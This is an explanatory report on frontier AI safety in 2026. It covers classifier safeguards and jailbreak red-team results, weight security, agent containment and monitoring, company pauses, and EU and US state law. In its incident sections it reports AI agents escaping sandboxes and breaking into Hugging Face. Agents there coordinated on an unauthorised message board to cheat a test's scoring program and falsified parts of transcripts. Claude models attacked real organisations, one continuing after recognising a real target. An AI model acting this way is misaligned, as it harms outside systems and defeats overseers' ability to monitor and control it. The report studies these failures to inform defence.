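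*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses work the model has already done. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The older version judged them separately and could miss harm that was apparent only from the two combined. The final decision uses the scores from both stages. Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive because a flag from it triggers a closer check rather than a refusal.

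To test the system, Anthropic asked people to find a universal jailbreak for eight questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. It ran the same kind of test on three earlier designs.

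| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
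| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reductions in running cost and refusals are large and convincing. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000, compared with 38,000 at the 0.38% rate Anthropic reported for the first generation.

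The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it were no better than the design in the row above, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the older system, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. These estimates assume that the attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled, which is doubtful because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

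No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Paid testers found none for the design above it either, but outside experts later found one using automated tools. The test covered only weapons, and everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic. The 86% and 4.4% figures apply only to the first generation, because the later test counted successful strategies rather than the share of attacks that worked.

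A classifier also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A red-team test can't find this kind of failure because it only measures how well the classifier works where the company has installed it.

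### Checking and monitoring users

The same request can be routine from a vaccine laboratory but alarming from an anonymous account. Developers can therefore verify who their customers are and give approved ones more access, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. They can also release a model to a small group first and observe the results.

Customer checks mostly burden legitimate users. A large bank can prove that it has a security team, while an independent researcher may struggle to prove that they are legitimate. The checks fail if an attacker steals an approved account or a trusted customer has bad intentions, and either failure is more serious than misuse of an ordinary account because approved accounts have fewer restrictions.

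Monitoring means looking for misuse across many conversations, including patterns that no single request would reveal. A developer that finds misuse can warn the user, close the account or alert the authorities. Closing an account may interrupt a cyberattack that takes weeks, but it comes too late to take back instructions that someone has already copied.

Real misuse is also rare, which makes it expensive to find. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 people working full time. A company can use another model to sort the alerts, but then it also has to trust that model.

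### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and could train away its refusals. Of the safeguards described so far, only data filtering would still offer some protection. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem from the day of release.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a company should be able to stop in most cases.

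| Security level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
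| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels help because "strong security" means little until a company says whom it expects to keep out. Google DeepMind's decision in April to plan for disloyal staff and well-funded criminals, for example, is roughly a move from level 2 to level 3. RAND recommended that companies keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to the weights. This slows research, because many of the people who need the weights use them every day.

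The leading companies do not claim to have solved this problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the theft and sabotage of models among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". OpenAI tightened access to its weights only after the Hugging Face attack, moving the models most involved into restricted storage and removing the copies from their original locations.

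### Containing agents and responding to incidents

Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox should prevent an agent from reaching the internet or the company's network unless the task requires access. Strict isolation makes tests less realistic and research slower, since many ordinary tasks involve downloading software or looking something up online.

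Containment matters most when developers test a model for dangerous abilities. To find out what the model can do, they turn off the classifiers and other safeguards that customers would encounter, so if the sandbox fails, there may be nothing else to stop the agent. Common causes of failure include a wrong setting, an unknown software flaw, or a shared service that connects the sandbox to outside systems.

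Developers therefore monitor agents as well. They can record an agent's actions and network traffic, and read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Monitoring every training run takes a lot of computing power. Monitoring also depends on accurate records and on a chain of thought that reflects what the agent is going to do.

Somebody then has to act on the alerts. An incident plan should specify who can stop a test, how to stop it and whom to notify. On-call staff need the authority to interrupt expensive work without being certain something is wrong, and the company has to accept that some interruptions will be unnecessary.

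Outside investigators may need extensive access afterwards. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A company that hasn't kept these records can't provide them later.

### Why layers have to fail independently

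Suppose a company has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a method that defeats all three layers. If each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, it still misses 10% in total. The share that gets past all three becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053³), which is about 5%. Fifty times as many attacks succeed as before, though each layer performs just as well on its own.

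A company needs to test its safety layers together, because testing each one separately would not show how often the second layer misses attacks that have already passed the first.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their external classifier agreed less closely about which exchanges were dangerous than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe costs far less to run. A company may therefore gain more from adding a cheap layer that works differently from its existing ones than from adding an expensive layer that resembles them.

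Even independent safeguards can fail, because attackers can try again. If one attack in 1,000 gets through, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account checks and monitoring help cut off users before they can make that many attempts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off the safeguards customers would encounter and relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

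In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim appears to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat.

The test itself contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing the systems around them. The agents had therefore learned to look for shortcuts, and many then received tasks that may have had no legitimate solution.

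OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.
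- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the test. It connected the agents to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

The monitoring produced warnings, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The people who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the incident as a damaged service and repaired the service, but the agents' behaviour was also a problem.

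The sandboxes also lacked enough independent barriers. Many depended on the same internal service, so weaknesses in that service gave many agents a way out. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, leaving research runs less well covered.

The agents' own failures were strongly correlated. During the main part of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Some had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Running many copies of a few models offers little protection if the copies are likely to make the same bad decisions.

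OpenAI has since cut outbound internet access across its research systems and put high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network isolation. It uses its own models to search for weaknesses in those systems. It has extended monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its frontier models, and the most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also changing its training to discourage models from cheating and communicating without authorisation.

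OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, so they ought to catch this one. It is still uncertain how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The records that monitoring depends on may also be unreliable. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The two accounts may refer to different records, but a company should find out which of its logs an agent can alter before relying on them.

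Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering account.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's analysis supports this view because it found that the models' training helped cause the attack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and tools it uses in products reduced agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Customers benefit from these protections, but OpenAI still has to test models without them to learn what the models can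 do.

### Breaches in tests by outside partners

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. A spot check can easily miss a failure this rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to encounter it.

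The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, which builds and carries out security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access. The models were trying to break into fictional companies and ended up attacking real ones.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of the sandbox, because they already had internet access without either company knowing. Anthropic said that checking every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented it.

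The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. It obtained access credentials and several hundred rows of company data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
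- An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that the system it had entered was real.

Anthropic noted that only its newest model stopped. This is weak evidence that more advanced models behave better, because there were only three models and they were doing different tasks.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. That explains the open connection but not why Opus 4.7 carried on. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also from Anthropic, acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection was not to blame. Anthropic later conceded in an assessment that its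 checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

Detection was slow as well. The earliest breach happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting the review, so the evidence was already in the records and nobody had looked for it.

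Meta and Google also had cases that involved Irregular. When several developers use the same testing company, one gap in its environment, or one misunderstanding about how to use it, can affect all of them. Outside testers provide expertise and some independence, but a developer has to check the testers' containment as carefully as its own.

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble and, like OpenAI, paused some training. By the time Anthropic announced that testing would resume, it had planned changes to containment and monitoring, along with new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, a number few companies could spare.

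Anthropic has also added a test that recreates some of the conditions behind the breaches. The model gets a hacking task that it can't solve within the permitted systems, in an environment with a configuration error, and Anthropic checks whether it stays within bounds. The test should catch a repeat of the same behaviour. Anthropic says that it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release, and that reducing the tendency to cheat gets harder as models become more advanced.

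## Do frameworks still oblige a company to stop?

Frameworks now oblige a company to stop only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals were doing. Most of its promises to stop now depend on what its competitors do, and reviewers say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their commitments too. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted important work in 2026, mostly because their managers chose to.

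### The original promise

Early frameworks barred a company from training or deploying a model past a threshold until the matching safeguards existed. If Anthropic expected its next model to help novices make a biological weapon, and had not yet secured the weights, it would have to delay the model. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In March 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR found in 2024 that the three detailed early policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

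### How Anthropic changed its policy

The changelog in Anthropic's current policy shows how the promise changed.

| Version | Changes that affect when Anthropic must stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Requires a pause if safeguards fall behind, and promises to define each safety level before a model reaches the one below it |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the pause, but replaces tests fixed in advance with a broader argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; drops a fixed sixfold buffer; allows six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three |
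| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring its "ASL-3" level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Makes promises to delay development depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |

The changes before version 3.0 kept the commitment to pause but weakened it by loosening the tests that trigger it. Anthropic had practical reasons for this, since specific methods went out of date and frequent assessments left its teams less time to improve those methods. But outsiders lost some of the fixed requirements they could have used to tell whether a pause was due.

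Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised one of these changes when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by then. The company replied that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but its 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

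Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
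- **All its close competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, because they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or because AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that could help design a new pandemic weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic would have to extend its protections and says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it would not have to pause.

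The two promises also leave a large gap, because neither applies if Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. That gap will probably widen as more companies reach the frontier. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is about 51% with three competitors and about 11% with ten. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, which it can hardly get from published documents.

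### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has kept more of the original rule. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards are still a condition of deployment and development at the "High" and "Critical" levels. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI itself decides whether this last condition has been met.

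OpenAI has separately promised to slow or stop work on any system it concludes it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This promise covers more than the named thresholds, and OpenAI alone decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner and comes mainly from the seven-expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. It urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and added that outsiders could not tell which body in the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Its main recommendations to Meta don't mention pausing.

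Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel described these changes as "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That is a reason to check the panel's judgement against the policies, and Anthropic's changelog supports the panel's judgement of that company. But the panel's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the pauses later that year.

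### When is it dangerous to pause alone?

Anthropic mainly argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This is a reasonable objection to a long pause but a much weaker one to a short pause, because a company that pauses for less time than its lead will still be ahead when it resumes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company that paused for six weeks could lose its place among the American leaders, but a Chinese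 developer would be unlikely to overtake it.

Google DeepMind argues that a release adds little risk when a rival's model is equally capable. That makes some sense for misuse, but not for loss of control, because one company's badly contained agents are no safer when another company has them too.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through loss of control. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 18%. If one developer stops, that chance falls to about 17%. So Anthropic is right that one company's pause does little to reduce the total risk, but in this simple example it still helps.

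To show that continuing would be safer, Anthropic also has to argue that its work reduces the risk from other developers. With ten equally risky developers, it would have to cut each rival's risk by about 11% to offset the risk it adds, but with 30 it would need to cut each rival's risk by only about 3%. The argument for continuing gets stronger as the number of developers grows, and stronger still if the company considering a pause is safer than average. But the company's work has to actually reduce its rivals' risk, and it can keep doing some safety research during a pause. While parts of its research were on hold in August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

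If every developer adopted Anthropic's terms, the same promises could have different effects depending on how careful the developers already were. Each company would have to match the others if all of them were careful and could prove it, but if none were, each could point to the others and continue.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all held back. Players in that position need an enforceable agreement. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits a milder model from game theory, the assurance game, where each player is willing to hold back as long as the others do, and so mostly needs trustworthy information about them.

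InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its September pause as the kind of choice it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards.

Critics also say the change damages trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" An unconditional promise can help solve the assurance problem because it gives rivals one fewer competitor to worry about. Anthropic gave up that advantage in February, although by its own account no developer had yet had to pause alone while others continued.

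Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that he doesn't explain how the company would recognise that point, or why it would then stop. Writing down a threshold in advance was supposed to settle both questions.

### The pauses of 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes the first halt of the summer, a small one. The company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. No capability threshold appears to have prompted the pause.

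In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Of all the pauses, this one came closest to being required by a framework, because the Critical rule applies during development and so gave OpenAI a formal reason to restrict work on Astra. The rule did not require a wider halt, and OpenAI presented the pause as carrying out its general promise to slow down when necessary.

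The pause was expensive. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had "incurred great cost", and outside experts estimated that the computing power used just to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The pause has ended, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

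OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering both training and internal use of its most capable models. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI has not tied the pause to a capability threshold, and it described the decision as a choice, which suggests that management made it.

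During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

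OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing Astra as a model it had held back. OpenAI strengthened the alignment requirements in its safety standards after July, so this decision seems to follow from newer internal rules rather than from the thresholds in the published framework.

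Anthropic's pauses were voluntary too. In August it suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and it does not appear to have said whether all of them are running again. Its two promises to delay would not have applied, because both require a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has not announced one.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had moved the planned start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. By then, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

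These decisions are evidence that companies can pause despite competition. Both companies made real sacrifices, and neither cited a rival as a reason to continue. But the pauses with known lengths lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and most followed embarrassing incidents, so they are little evidence of what either company would do if a problem took a year to fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the changes "a good first step" but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions".

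### Making safety a condition of training

Under a threshold system, a developer stops when it finds a dangerous ability and lacks the safeguards for it. OpenAI's proposal of 29 September would instead have developers stop a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning unless they have a safety case showing that the run is safe enough to continue.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case covers a system in a particular setting. The case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not let an agent cause serious harm outside the company". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use this method for both development and deployment decisions.

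The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three areas that OpenAI's guidelines cover:

- **Alignment.** The developer checks its training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and penalises models that try to exploit the test environment. It tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested, and sets limits beyond which work cannot continue. Automated graders don't see a model's chain of thought, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.
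- **Containment.** The developer repeatedly uses versions of the model from partway through training to attack its own sandboxes, and tests every service that the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for harmful actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The Hugging Face attack shows how a safety case could help. OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet weeks earlier. That observation would have contradicted the safety case's claim that the sandboxes isolated the agents, and the company would have had to repair the argument before continuing. This only works if the people who see the evidence know which claim it undermines.

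The proposal is still limited, since it covers reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework for them. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

A company that writes its own safety case can also choose favourable evidence or accept a weak argument, especially when a delay would be expensive. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's legislative proposal would go further and let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

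## What does the law now require, and of which companies?

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois now make parts of a frontier safety framework compulsory. The EU's safety rules start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The American laws start at ten times that, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of these laws sets a level of dangerous ability at which a company must stop work. The state laws mainly require a developer to write its own safety rules, follow them and report what it finds. The EU's regulator can also take a model off the market.

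| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | A model above 10^26 FLOP; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; register with the state | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
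| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | An independent auditor; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
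| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |

### The European Union

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

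The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can add a model below that threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

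Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists what the developer of a systemic-risk model has to do:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a developer from these duties.

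The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which gives more detail in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. In the summer of 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

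METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based on that chapter might look like. The developer always analyses cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimates when they will reach it. It runs light tests during training, does a full assessment before release, and reports to the AI Office. It gives independent evaluators access to the most capable version of the model, with its reasoning visible and few safeguards in place. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code. The example also includes good practice from other sources.

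In METR's example, the developer continues to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This condition is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the American laws and, unlike Anthropic's promises to delay, does not depend on how careful competitors are. The developer judges the risk, but the AI Office can examine that judgement.

The Code has two exceptions that help companies behind the frontier. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need strong security for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

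Developers do not have to publish everything they write under the Code and can release summaries instead. Mistral, for example, had signed the Code but was on METR's December 2025 list of companies without a published framework. It could have a framework that only regulators have seen.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 staff, and that the Commission can interview a company's employees and has opened a confidential whistleblower channel.

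The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They followed the summer's incidents in which models escaped from their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The article also reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

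Reports differ on which companies the European Commission sent which questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, sent to developers the Commission hasn't named, and another about copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 links the 30 companies to the safety and security questions. Mondaq's version seems more likely because it explains that the 30 had all failed to publish the required summaries of their training data. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and in mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

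### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model it already has. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a big corporation's small AI subsidiary would count as large.

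Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

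Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

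A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so a published promise now has some legal force. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law would at most have required it to explain the change. The penalty may encourage vague wording, because a breach of a vague promise is hard to prove. A penalty of $1 million per violation is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million mark.

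The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

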